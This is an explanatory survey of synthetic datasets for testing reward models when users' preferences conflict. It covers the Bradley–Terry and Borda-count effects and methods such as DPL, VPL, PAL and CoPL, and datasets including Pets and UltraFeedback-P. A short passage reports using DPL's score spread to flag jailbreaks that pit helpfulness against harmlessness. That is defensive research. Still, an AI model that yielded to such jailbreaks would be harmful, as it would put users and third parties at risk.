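# Synthetic datasets for testing reward learning from conflicting user preferences

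## What does reward learning assume about users, and why test it on invented ones?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that turns people's choices into numerical scores. A developer shows someone two outputs for the same prompt, such as two chatbot answers or two generated images, and records which one the person prefers as a preference pair. The developer uses many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, usually a neural network, whose scores are meant to predict which outputs people prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot or image generator until its outputs score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

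Most reward models are single-reward models, which score an output the same way for every user. But people disagree about how long, blunt or cautious an answer should be. Researchers have therefore proposed reward models that allow for disagreement, and have built datasets with synthetic users to test them. In these datasets, a rule, a model or an invented persona labels pairs of outputs in place of a person, and the builder knows in advance which users conflict and over what. A dataset is semi-synthetic if the builder adds disagreement by altering real prompts, outputs or labels.

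### From choices to scores

Almost all reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs. The probability that a user prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice as well as scores of 50 and 0. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces the loss −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which raises the preferred output's score and lowers the other's.

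The formula allows a user who prefers A overall to sometimes pick B, and more often when they like the two almost equally. But it has no term for which user is choosing. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this the assumption of homogeneous feedback, meaning that all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. Under this assumption, when two people choose differently, the difference is due only to chance.

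Suppose 60% of the labels comparing outputs A and B favour A. Every user might score A about 0.4 higher than B and pick it six times in ten, or 60% of users might always pick A while the rest always pick B. The pooled labels look the same in both cases, but a developer should average over the noise in the first and might want to give the two groups different outputs in the second.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only which way a population leans on average, however many are collected. An even split could come from a population of coin-flippers, from two firm camps of equal size, or from people who have no preference but had to choose. Asking the same people twice separates the first two cases. Coin-flippers disagree with their own earlier answers half the time, as often as they disagree with a stranger's. In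 the two firm camps, strangers still disagree half the time, but nobody disagrees with their own earlier answer. In general, the gap between the two rates equals half the variance, across people, of their individual leanings. Finding the people with no preference also requires an option to abstain. The proofs assume that a person's two answers are independent once the leaning is fixed, which would fail if people remembered their first answer. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on data generated from the same mathematical model.

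### One reward for a divided population

A single-reward model trained on a divided population still ranks the outputs, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is not given to the reward model, such as who the annotator was, which instructions the annotator had, or the day of the week. They prove that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here equals the average probability that an option beats the others. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score.

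In an example with three outputs, 60% of users rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Each row of the table gives the share of users who prefer that row's output to each column's output, the sum of those shares (the average number of wins against the two rivals), and the output's best-fitting Bradley–Terry score, with C's score set to zero.

| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average wins | Fitted score |
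|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 | 0.00 |

The fitted model ranks B first, although A wins every head-to-head vote. It puts the chance that a user prefers A to B at 42%, when the true share is 60%. At the best fit, each output's predicted wins, added up over its rivals, must equal its wins in the data. An output with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the model ranks outputs by their total wins. B has the highest total because it wins every comparison with C.

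B is a reasonable winner, since it is nobody's last choice, while A is last for four users in ten. A committee might well settle on B. Here, though, B wins because of a rule built into the loss function, which no committee chose. The winner also depends on what else is in the dataset. If C is removed, A wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In one of the paper's examples, two equally large types of user disagree over two responses. When a third response rises from 2% to 4% of the sampled alternatives, the top two change places, even with unlimited data.

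The Borda count can also favour an output that few people care for. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. The medium summary has the lowest average reward and the highest Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking learned from comparisons matches a ranking by average reward if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently for each. In general, however, no algorithm can recover the average from anonymous comparisons, because a choice doesn't show how much the user cares. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students,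 while a minority needs that information badly. The comparisons show that most users prefer answers without it, but not how much more it matters to the minority.

It helps to know which user gave each label. Shirali and colleagues find that even a second label from the same user, attached to each pair, allows an approximate correction to DPO. Personalized reward models, whose scores depend on information about the user, also need this kind of data.

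### Learners that allow for disagreement

"Multimodal" has two meanings in this literature. In statistics, it describes a distribution with several peaks, and *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) uses it in that sense. If one group of users strongly prefers detailed answers and another strongly prefers concise ones, the population's preferences have two peaks, and a single Bradley–Terry model gives an estimate somewhere between them. In much of machine learning, however, "multimodal" describes a system that handles several media, such as text and images. *PAL* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) uses "modality" in this second sense when it tests one method on both text and images. Below, "multimodal" always refers to peaks in a population's preferences, whether the dataset contains text, images or both.

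Tests on synthetic users usually use the single-reward Bradley–Terry model as the baseline. The methods compared with it differ in what they are designed to recover about the population and in what they require of the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which replaces the single score for each output with a distribution of scores. One version learns a mean and a variance, and the other learns a set of probabilities over evenly spaced score values. A wide distribution marks an output on which the labels conflict. To test this, they used a public dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and computed the share of the variation in scores that the outputs account for. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness half alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness half alone,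 and 0.53 on the two together. DPL works without labels identifying users, so it cannot identify which user holds which preference.

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, tries to learn about each user from their behaviour. It trains an encoder and a reward model together with a variational objective. The encoder takes a few pairs that one user has already labelled, called context pairs, and produces a probability distribution over a short vector that represents the user. The reward model then scores a new output using a vector drawn from that distribution. The vector is a latent variable, meaning that its value isn't in the data and the encoder has to infer it. VPL needs several labels known to come from the same person, but no names or demographic details.

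PAL, short for pluralistic alignment, represents each user as a point in a geometric space. It builds on the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) explain the model in *PAL*, an earlier preprint on the method. Each person has an ideal point, each option is also a point, and the person tends to prefer whichever option is nearer. The more the two distances differ, the more reliably the person chooses the nearer option. PAL learns the space and a small number K of prototype points from everyone's labels, and it describes each user as a weighted average of the prototypes. A second version lets the user's point move with the prompt. PAL has to learn only K weights for a new user, so it needs few labels from them. However, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot represent someone whose tastes fall outside the region that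 the prototypes span.

### Why invent the users?

Data from real people that are suitable for testing these methods are scarce. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers commonly merge many annotators' labels by majority vote. The merged dataset no longer shows who disagreed. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that few datasets have the features personalized preference learning requires, and that researchers typically evaluate such methods on users simulated by language models.

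Even when a dataset identifies its users, it often has little data from each. *PersonalLLM* (2024) names the sparse feedback that most users give as a central challenge of personalization. PRISM, a collection of rated conversations with language models that Kirk and colleagues use, has 1,500 participants and 8,011 conversations, or between five and six per person. Reddit TL;DR, a set of human judgements on summaries of Reddit posts, can provide far more data per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) dropped every annotator with fewer than 50 labels for its experiments, which left 40 people with about 3,750 pairs each. However, that is a small number of people, and they all judged one narrow task. A builder of synthetic users can create as many people, and as many labels from each, as the experiment needs.

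More ordinary data would not solve a second problem, which is that researchers usually cannot tell why a reward model's prediction differs from a real person's choice. Either the model has misjudged the person or the person has made a choice they would not repeat, and few preference datasets contain the repeated questions that would help distinguish the two. Dong and colleagues suggest that people's consistency with themselves is probably below 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A synthetic user's true preference is recorded, so researchers can check each prediction against it. They can also check whether the vectors that VPL infers, or the weights that PAL assigns, sort the users into the groups the dataset's builder created.

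Chen and colleagues add a reason based on how companies and laboratories collect labels. Annotators often work from a strict rubric, a set of written criteria for the better output, and project managers monitor how well they follow it. They think such labels reproduce the rubric's criteria and lose the annotators' own preferences. As evidence, they cite Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of human choices between generated images. PAL could beat the best earlier reward model on this dataset with a single prototype, which means without personalization. If the annotators had disagreed deeply, using only one prototype should have hurt its performance.

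That evidence is indirect, because a better single-reward model can also beat a worse one on data with conflicting preferences. Chen and colleagues also count Reddit TL;DR among the datasets collected with strict rubrics. For its five most active annotators, Dong and colleagues found at least one dissenter on 49% of the pairs, although a majority vote still matched each annotator's labels 81% to 87% of the time. Without repeated labels, we can't tell how much of this disagreement is lasting. A rubric can reduce disagreement without removing it all, and what remains may be too small or too noisy to show whether a personalized method works. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a known amount of conflict.

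This control makes the data less realistic. Synthetic users who follow a fixed rule never contradict themselves, and they disagree with each other only in the ways the dataset's builder chose.

### The parts of a synthetic dataset

The builder faces the same decisions whatever method they use to make the users. The worked example's population, with its 60% and 40% groups, is enough to show them.

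- Outputs: the prompts and the candidate responses or images. Here there are only A, B and C. Their variety limits what users can disagree about.
- Scoring functions: one for each preference group, a set of synthetic users who share a rule. The majority might score A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, the minority at 0, 2 and 1. This makes A–B and A–C conflicting pairs, pairs that at least two groups label in opposite ways. On B–C everyone agrees.
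- Group sizes: 60% and 40%. At 50% each, the Borda count would put B further ahead. With a majority of 90%, A would come first.
- Labelling rule and noise: a user may always pick the output with the higher score, or may pick it with the Bradley–Terry probability. Under the second rule, a majority user with the scores above prefers A to B only 73% of the time. A builder can also flip a fixed share of labels at random.
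- Context pairs: the labelled pairs from one user that a method sees before it predicts that user's other choices. A context made up of B–C alone is worthless here, because both groups answer it alike. One noise-free answer on A–B gives the group away.
- Split: which users and which pairs the builder holds back for testing.

The split between seen and unseen users determines what kind of generalization a test measures. Seen users have labels in the training data, and the method must predict their choices on new pairs. Unseen users appear only at test time, and the method must adapt to them using their context pairs or a short round of extra training. *One Adapts to Any* puts half the users in each category and gives the method 50 training pairs for each unseen Reddit user. An unseen synthetic user may belong to a group that was in the training data, in which case the method only has to recognise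 the group. A user from a group that was missing from the training data is harder to model, and PAL may be unable to do so if the user's preference lies beyond its prototypes.

A small dataset in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) has most of these parts. It contains 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters over 20 prompts, or about 16 comparisons per rater. The raters fall into three groups, each with consistent preferences that conflict with those of the other groups, for instance on whether answers should be concise or detailed. The researchers trained on three quarters of the raters and tested on the rest, so every test rater is an unseen user. They used the raters' true groups only for evaluation.

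## How is a population of conflicting users built from scratch?

When a builder starts without data, the options that users compare can be points on a line, movements of a simulated robot, or sentences.

### Users on a line

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) uses an invented population of two coffee drinkers, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes it hot. For each comparison, a program draws two temperatures at random, picks one of the drinkers at random, and stores that drinker's choice of temperature without the drinker's identity.

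Each drinker's taste is a bell curve (a Gaussian) over a temperature scale from −10 to 10 that peaks at their favourite temperature. If p(A) and p(B) are the heights of the curve at two temperatures, the drinker picks A with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the height as the score. The iced-coffee drinker makes 40% of the choices and has a curve that peaks at −2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The hot-coffee drinker makes the other 60% and has a curve that peaks at 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1.

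The width of the curve controls how consistent a drinker's choices are. The score falls with the square of the distance from the peak, and faster on a narrow curve. A coffee one unit from a drinker's favourite scores 8 points lower for the iced-coffee drinker, who will almost never choose it over the favourite. It scores only half a point lower for the hot-coffee drinker, who will choose it 38% of the time.

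Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model on these choices as if one person had made them all. It learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither drinker enjoys. The explanation is the Borda count, which is the chance that a coffee beats another one drawn at random from the scale. The table gives this count for each coffee, calculated from the two curves.

| Temperature | Iced-coffee drinker | Hot-coffee drinker | Both, weighted 40:60 |
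|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 (favourite iced) | 98% | 50% | 69% |
| 0 | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 88% | 78% |
| 2.5 (favourite hot) | 50% | 92% | 75% |

Each drinker's favourite coffee loses half its comparisons when the other drinker judges. A coffee between the two favourites does fairly well with both drinkers, and the highest total is close to 1.25.

A single person can also have two favourites. Dumoulin and colleagues merged the two curves, with the same 40:60 weights, into one annotator who likes coffee either iced or hot. A reward model trained on 32,768 of this annotator's choices recovered both peaks. This annotator's labels differ sharply from those of the two separate drinkers. The single annotator chooses iced coffee at −2.5 over lukewarm coffee at 0 98% of the time. The two drinkers together choose it only 40% of the time, because the hot-coffee drinker always prefers the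 lukewarm cup. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a work on robots, similarly treats learning several reward functions and learning one nonlinear function as separate problems.

Poddar and colleagues used the same procedure with four annotators and compared three kinds of learner. The single-reward model averaged the four curves. DPL, which Siththaranjan and colleagues had already tried on a one-dimensional set of options, gave a wide distribution of scores that did not show the separate peaks. VPL recovered all four curves, and it is the only one of the three that uses information about which labels came from the same annotator.

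### Separating users without knowing who they are

A learner can sometimes separate users even when the labels are anonymous. Dumoulin and colleagues did this for the coffee drinkers by training two slightly different copies of their model together and predicting each choice with a weighted average of the copies' predictions. The copies diverged during training until each fit one drinker's curve. But they had to specify the number of annotators in advance, and the approach failed on sentences.

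Anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish some populations, no matter how many are collected. Suppose half the users rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50:50. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. A few complete rankings would distinguish these two populations.

*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) simulates users, called experts, who rank trajectories. A trajectory is a recording of everything a robot did in one attempt at a task, described by numerical features such as its length or the robot's final speed. An expert scores each trajectory with a weighted sum of these features, using weights drawn at random from a bell curve. To rank six trajectories, the expert picks a favourite at random, with higher-scoring trajectories more likely to be picked, then picks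 again from the remaining five, and so on.

The rankings use six trajectories because of a theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia. A learner with unlimited rankings of K items can identify a mixture of M experts if M is at most ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark means a factorial. Six is the smallest K that meets this condition for two experts.

The trajectories came from two tasks. In LunarLander, a simple computer game, the player steers a spacecraft towards a landing pad. Myers and colleagues generated 1,000 attempts by training players on ten random reward functions. In the other task, a Fetch robot puts a banana on a shelf. The 351 trajectories for this task cover every combination of three shelves, three speeds, three grips and 13 positions on the shelf.

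The researchers simulated 100 pairs of experts, with each expert giving a random share of the pair's answers, and collected 15 rankings from each pair. They measured how far the learned weights were from the true ones. The error of the model with two reward functions fell as it received more rankings. The single-reward model's median error stayed roughly flat, and its average error grew, mostly because of pairs whose weights were far apart.

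In another test with five experts, Myers and colleagues varied the number of reward functions given to the learner. It did best with five or seven, and only the version with one did significantly worse. So a builder can overestimate the number of groups without much harm, at least on this dataset. The rankings still had six items, although the theorem's guarantee for five experts requires eight. Learning can succeed with fewer because the theorem gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

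Myers and colleagues also ran the tasks with people. In LunarLander, 24 participants ranked attempts under one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible. The instruction changed at random from one ranking to the next and was not given to the learner. In the banana task, 26 participants worked in pairs and followed their own preferences about the shelves. The researchers compared a two-reward model with a simple single-reward baseline built from the features of the top-ranked trajectories. They scored both by the log-likelihood of new rankings, where a higher number means a better prediction.

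In LunarLander, where the experimenters assigned the conflict, the two-reward model scored −5.91 against −8.23, a clear difference. On the banana task, where people used their own preferences, it scored −4.70 against −5.21, which could be chance (p = 0.11). However, the banana task had only 13 pairs of people, and some pairs may have largely agreed.

### Robots that serve different users

Poddar and colleagues avoid the problem of anonymous pairs differently, by keeping pairwise labels but recording which ones came from the same user. They built four simulated control tasks in which a robot must infer what its current user wants.

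| Task | What users disagree about | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | Which marked goal the agent should reach | Two goals, and ten in a harder version |
| Robot arm | Where on a table the arm should put a box | Two locations |
| Household rearrangement | Where in a home the robot should leave a bowl | Five users, and 100 in a larger version |
| Household tidying | Whether to sort kitchen objects by function or by material | Two ways of sorting |

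Each user in these tasks is a reward function with a built-in goal. In the maze, the user compares two positions and prefers the one with the shorter path to their goal. A program calculates the path around the walls, so the preferred position can be farther from the goal in a straight line.

The robot arm gets a small reward for approaching the box, more for holding it, more again for holding it at the user's location, and by far the most for releasing it there. In the rearrangement task, each user has a random ranking of five places: a desk, a room, a dining area, a coffee table and a sofa. There are 120 possible rankings, so the version with 100 users could include most of them.

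The researchers trained a reward model on the users' labels, then used it to train a policy, the rule a robot uses to choose its actions. For the maze and the arm, the policy learned from stored trajectories without rewards. For each trajectory, the program drew a random user vector and added the rewards that VPL predicted for that user. At test time, the policy chose actions using the vector that VPL inferred from the new user's context pairs.

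In the maze, the policies trained on single-reward and DPL scores headed for a wrong goal, and on the table they chose between the two locations at random. In the rearrangement task, most users ranked the desk first, so the single-reward model sent the bowl there even for users who preferred another location. When tidying, the baselines placed objects correctly only where both ways of sorting gave the same placement or where the user sorted the way the model had learned.

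VPL's policies succeeded more often on all four tasks. In the two-goal maze, they did nearly as well as an oracle policy with access to each user's true goal. VPL also still did better with ten goals and with 100 users.

In the tasks with two equally common goals, the baselines could satisfy at most half of the users because they had no information about the individual user. These results therefore show that VPL can infer a user's goal from a few labels and act on it, which is harder than predicting labels. The comparison included no other personalized methods, so it doesn't establish that VPL does this better than they do.

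The tasks also showed that VPL can learn large rewards for one user and small ones for another, a problem that may not show up in label prediction. A policy that has to serve both users then trains badly. Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the user prefers this state to a sample of 1,000 others. That average is a Borda count for one user, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The change improved the policies in the maze. For the robot arm, dividing by the largest reward worked about as well.

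In the tidying task, some context pairs involved objects that both kinds of user put in the same place, so those pairs could not show which kind a user was. Accuracy rose with the number of pairs, but when the researchers chose the pairs expected to reveal most about the user, the policy did as well with half as many.

### Users who read sentences

Text is harder to score than a position in a maze, so Dumoulin and colleagues used language models to score it. They trained one model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and treated each as an annotator. Each annotator's score for a sentence was the logarithm of the probability its model assigned to the sentence.

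This rule at first gave the wrong preferences. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each at most 1, so any model gives long sentences low probabilities. The annotator trained on long sentences preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time. After the researchers divided each score by the sentence's length, that figure fell to 5%. Even someone who knows a synthetic user's exact rule may therefore need to check the labels to find out what that user prefers.

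The coffee result appeared again with the corrected rule. A language model tuned on both annotators' pooled choices often wrote medium-length sentences, which neither annotator favours. When the choices came from a single annotator who likes both short and long sentences, the tuned model wrote both.

*Pets*, the dataset that Poddar and colleagues made for testing VPL on text, avoids this scoring problem. Its users care only about which animal a sentence describes. The recipe has four steps:

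1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, writes 100 sentences about each of four animals: birds, dogs, cats and rabbits.
2. The builder defines two preference groups. One ranks the animals birds, dogs, cats, rabbits. The other ranks them birds, cats, dogs, rabbits.
3. For each data point, a program draws two different animals and one sentence about each. It labels the pair according to one group's ranking. The prompt is always the same request to talk about one kind of pet.
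4. The program adds one to four context pairs from the same user, each comparing a sentence about dogs with one about cats.

Here is an example from the paper.

| Part of the data point | Preferred sentence | Rejected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Pair to predict | "Birds exhibit complex social behaviors within flocks." | "Cats communicate through vocalizations." |
| Context pair | "Cats have a preference for certain types of litter." | "Dogs enjoy exploring their surroundings." |
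| Context pair | "Cats have a preferred scratching substrate." | "Dogs have a unique personality." |

Either context pair alone is enough to show that this user belongs to the group that prefers cats to dogs. But the context doesn't help here, because the pair to predict compares birds with cats, and both groups prefer birds.

Four animals allow six comparisons, and the groups agree on five of them. The full version of *Pets* includes all six, so a single-reward model can get most labels right without learning anything about the user. The divergent version keeps only comparisons of dogs with cats, so every correct label depends on the user's group. VPL predicted every label correctly in both versions.

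The language task in *Pets* is simple. There are 10,000 ways to pair a dog sentence with a cat sentence, but for every pair the model only has to recognise the animal in each sentence and work out which group the user belongs to. Poddar and colleagues call the dataset a didactic test, and use a larger one to test whether VPL works on more varied text.

### What the builder controls and what goes missing

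Myers and colleagues knew the scoring functions of their simulated experts, so they could measure the error in the learned weights. For the human participants, they had to test predictions of new rankings instead.

The builder can also change one property of the population while holding the rest fixed, which is how Dumoulin and colleagues could trace the lukewarm coffee to pooling two people's preferences. The builder can likewise increase the number of users from five to 100, or shrink a minority until a method no longer detects it.

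*Pets* is simple because it leaves out several features of real preference data. It has only one prompt, so preferences cannot depend on the question, whereas a real user might want a long answer about a medical diagnosis and a short one about the weather. Each sentence describes one animal, so users never have to judge an ambiguous output, such as a story about a dog and a cat. The groups also differ completely or not at all, so no user likes dogs only slightly more than cats.

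Users built from scratch can still differ by degree. The coffee drinkers vary in how firmly they hold their preferences, and the random weights of Myers and colleagues' experts make some pairs nearly agree while others clash. These differences are possible because the options have numerical properties, such as temperature, speed, or distance from the landing pad. Sentences don't come with such numbers, so creating the same range of users for text requires another source of scores.

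## How is an existing preference dataset turned into one with users who disagree?

Some text datasets already include the scores needed to simulate users who disagree. UltraFeedback is a public collection of prompts and chatbot responses in which GPT-4 rated each response on four attributes: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Averaging the four ratings gives an ordinary preference dataset with one winner per pair. A builder who keeps the ratings separate has four scoring functions for real prompts without collecting new labels.

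### One attribute per user

Poddar and colleagues used the separate ratings to build UltraFeedback-P, the larger text dataset they tested VPL on after *Pets*. Each synthetic user judges responses by only one attribute. The helpfulness user, for example, prefers the response with the higher helpfulness rating, even if the other response is far more honest. The UF-P-2 version has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, while UF-P-4 has a user for each of the four attributes.

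The researchers wanted a dataset that no model could fit without learning about the users, so they removed response pairs on which users agreed. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a day in a small town. Response A is a full schedule with invented opening times, and response B is a shorter schedule that states the opening times are unknown. GPT-4 might rate A higher for helpfulness and B higher for honesty. The table gives invented ratings for this pair and two others, with A's rating before B's.

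| Pair | Helpfulness | Honesty | Instruction following | Truthfulness | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting (the day plan) | 5, 3 | 2, 5 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | Kept for both users | Kept for three users |
| Agreed | 5, 3 | 4, 3 | 5, 2 | 4, 3 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Tied | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | Dropped | Kept for three users |

UF-P-2 keeps only the day plan. Its filter removes the agreed pair because both users pick A. It also removes pairs on which either user is undecided, such as the tied pair, where the helpfulness user has no preference.

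UF-P-4 applies two filters. The first drops any pair on which all four users agree. The second drops, for each user, any remaining pair whose responses score equally on that user's attribute. The day plan therefore stays in the dataset for everyone except the instruction-following user. The tied pair stays for everyone except the helpfulness user, and of the three users who keep it, the truthfulness user disagrees with the other two.

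This order may let some undisputed pairs through. Suppose three users prefer A and the fourth has a tie. If the first filter doesn't count a tie as agreement, the pair passes. The second filter then removes the pair for the fourth user, leaving three labels that all favour A.

After filtering, UF-P-2 has about 4,000 pairs labelled by each user, and UF-P-4 has about 7,500 per user.

Each pair to predict comes with context pairs from the same user, eight in UF-P-2 and between two and eight in UF-P-4. Poddar and colleagues drew these context pairs from a small fixed pool of 100 pairs in their experiments with GPT-2 and 16 in those with the larger Llama 2. They compare the pool to a survey from which each new user answers a few questions.

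In UF-P-2 the users disagree on every pair, so one noise-free answer is enough to identify the user. Identifying the user is harder in UF-P-4. A pair has only two possible answers, so when three or four users label it, at least two of them must agree. One answer can therefore leave several candidates, and a second answer may not separate them either.

To imitate less consistent users, Poddar and colleagues flipped some of the context answers at test time. With 25% of the answers flipped, VPL still predicted preferences better than the earlier methods, and longer contexts made it more robust. At 50%, the answers carry no information about the user, and VPL did no better than a single-reward model.

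### Why so few pairs conflict

Poddar and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as 64,000 pairs of responses, which would mean that UF-P-2 kept about 6% of the pairs. If the 64,000 are prompts with several responses each, UltraFeedback had more pairs and UF-P-2 kept a smaller share.

Ties, correlated ratings or both could explain such a low share. If the helpfulness and honesty ratings were unrelated and never tied, the two users would conflict on half of all pairs. For ties alone to reduce this to 6%, each user would have to be undecided on about 65% of the pairs, assuming that one user's ties are independent of the other's. That is a high rate, so the ratings are probably correlated as well, since a careful, well-informed answer tends to be both more helpful and more honest than a confused one. But the 6% figure alone isn't enough to measure the correlation, because it also depends on how often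 ties occur.

UF-P-4 keeps more pairs because a conflict between any two of the four attributes is enough to include a pair, and because a tie removes only one user's label.

Some of the correlation may come from the judge. GPT-4 produced the ratings for every "user", and a response it judges good overall may get high ratings on all four attributes. The users can also share GPT-4's biases. If it overrates confident prose on every attribute, no user in the dataset will mark that prose down. Four people who cared about different things might disagree more often, and over different responses.

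Filtering can also concentrate the judge's mistakes. Suppose helpfulness and honesty truly conflict on 5% of pairs, and rating errors create a false conflict on another 3%. If the filter keeps only conflicting pairs, the false conflicts make up three eighths of the filtered dataset. A model that fails to predict these labels may have assessed the responses more accurately than the judge did.

The one-attribute rule also exaggerates how people differ. Someone who values honesty usually wants a helpful answer too, and might accept a slightly less honest response that is much more helpful. The honesty user never makes this trade, because the rule compares only honesty ratings. A builder could create milder disagreements by giving each user a weighted sum of the four ratings, as Myers and colleagues did with the features of robot trajectories.

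### Ten thousand users with a few labels each

UltraFeedback-P has a few users with thousands of labels each, whereas a real service has many users who each give little feedback. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) adapted the dataset to this situation by creating 10,000 users, dividing them evenly among the preference groups, and having each one label a small random selection from a shared set of 25,993 pairs.

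| Version | Preference groups | Labels per user |
|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2-ALL | 2 | Exactly 8 |
| UF-P-2-AVG | 2 | 1 to 15, with an average of 8 |
| UF-P-4-ALL | 4 | Exactly 16 |
| UF-P-4-AVG | 4 | 1 to 31, with an average of 16 |

With eight labels per user, each pair receives about three labels in total. Two random users have about a 1 in 400 chance of having labelled a pair in common, so a learner can't find like-minded users just by comparing their labels on the same pairs.

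CoPL (collaborative preference learning) borrows a technique from recommendation systems. It builds a graph that links each user to the responses they preferred and those they rejected, and a neural network passes information along the links. Two users with no response pairs in common can still influence each other's representations through a third user who shares pairs with both. CoPL represents an unseen user as a weighted average of seen users who preferred some of the same responses, giving the most weight to those whose predicted preferences best fit the new user's labels.

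Choi and colleagues tested each seen user on 10 new pairs. They also tested 100 unseen users on 50 pairs each, after each user had provided 8 or 16 labels. The large population makes the labels sparse but adds no new tastes. In the two-group versions, 5,000 users follow the same helpfulness ratings and differ only in which pairs they labeled.

Despite their similar names, the two-group versions also differ from the original UF-P-2 by including pairs that the helpfulness and honesty users label alike. These pairs come from UF-P-4, from which Choi and colleagues built all four versions. Their separate accuracy figures for agreed and conflicting pairs imply that the two users agree on about 48% of the test pairs in UF-P-2-ALL. The original has no agreed pairs, so a single-reward model can learn much more from Choi and colleagues' version.

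### Two aims in one dataset

A builder can also create disagreement by merging datasets in which people followed different instructions. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. They trained one model on both sets of labels without including which instruction each rater had followed.

If someone asks how to get into a locked house, a rater judging helpfulness might prefer detailed steps, while a rater judging harmlessness might prefer a refusal. A model trained with DPL on both kinds of label predicts a wide distribution of scores where the labels conflict.

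Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the learned score distributions to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so the responses they produce should get a wide distribution, which a developer can penalize.

Suppose a harmful answer scores 4 by the standards of one part of the data and −3 by those of the other, while a refusal scores 0 by both. The harmful answer averages 0.5, so a model that ranks by average score places it above the refusal. Its scores have a standard deviation of 3.5, so subtracting one standard deviation from each average lowers the harmful answer to −3 and leaves the refusal at 0. In the actual experiment, a cautious ranking of this kind greatly reduced how often the model preferred jailbroken responses.

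*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) reused the single-reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues had trained on HH-RLHF, and compared it with DPL and other methods on two measures. The first is the jailbreak rate, the percentage of jailbreak prompts for which a model scores the jailbroken response higher. The second is how often the model scores the more helpful response to a harmless prompt higher. Both are needed because a reward model that always scored the less informative response higher could have a very low jailbreak rate but be useless for training a chatbot.

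An advantage of merged data over UltraFeedback-P is that people chose the labels. But the raters in the two parts may not have had different preferences, since the same person could have worked on both and followed the instructions for each. A method that separates the two parts has therefore separated two tasks, which may be easier than separating two people doing the same task.

Merged data also has only one side's label for each pair, whereas UF-P-2 records how both users judged every pair. A pair from the helpfulness part has no harmlessness label, so researchers can't check what a harmlessness rater would have chosen. They can show that DPL's distributions widen when they add the second part, but not whether the two aims conflict on a given pair.

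The instruction is also not perfectly hidden. A prompt that asks for something dangerous is more likely to come from the harmlessness part, so a reward model can partly predict from the prompt which standard to apply. A builder could prevent this by having raters judge the same prompts and responses under both instructions, but that would require collecting new labels.

### A majority and a minority

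Replacing the original labels with a simple rule avoids these problems, because the builder can calculate which item each user would prefer in every pair. Li, Lipton and Leqi made such a version of Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of judgements on summaries. A majority of its users prefer the longer summary and a minority prefer the shorter one, so the two groups disagree on every pair whose summaries differ in length.

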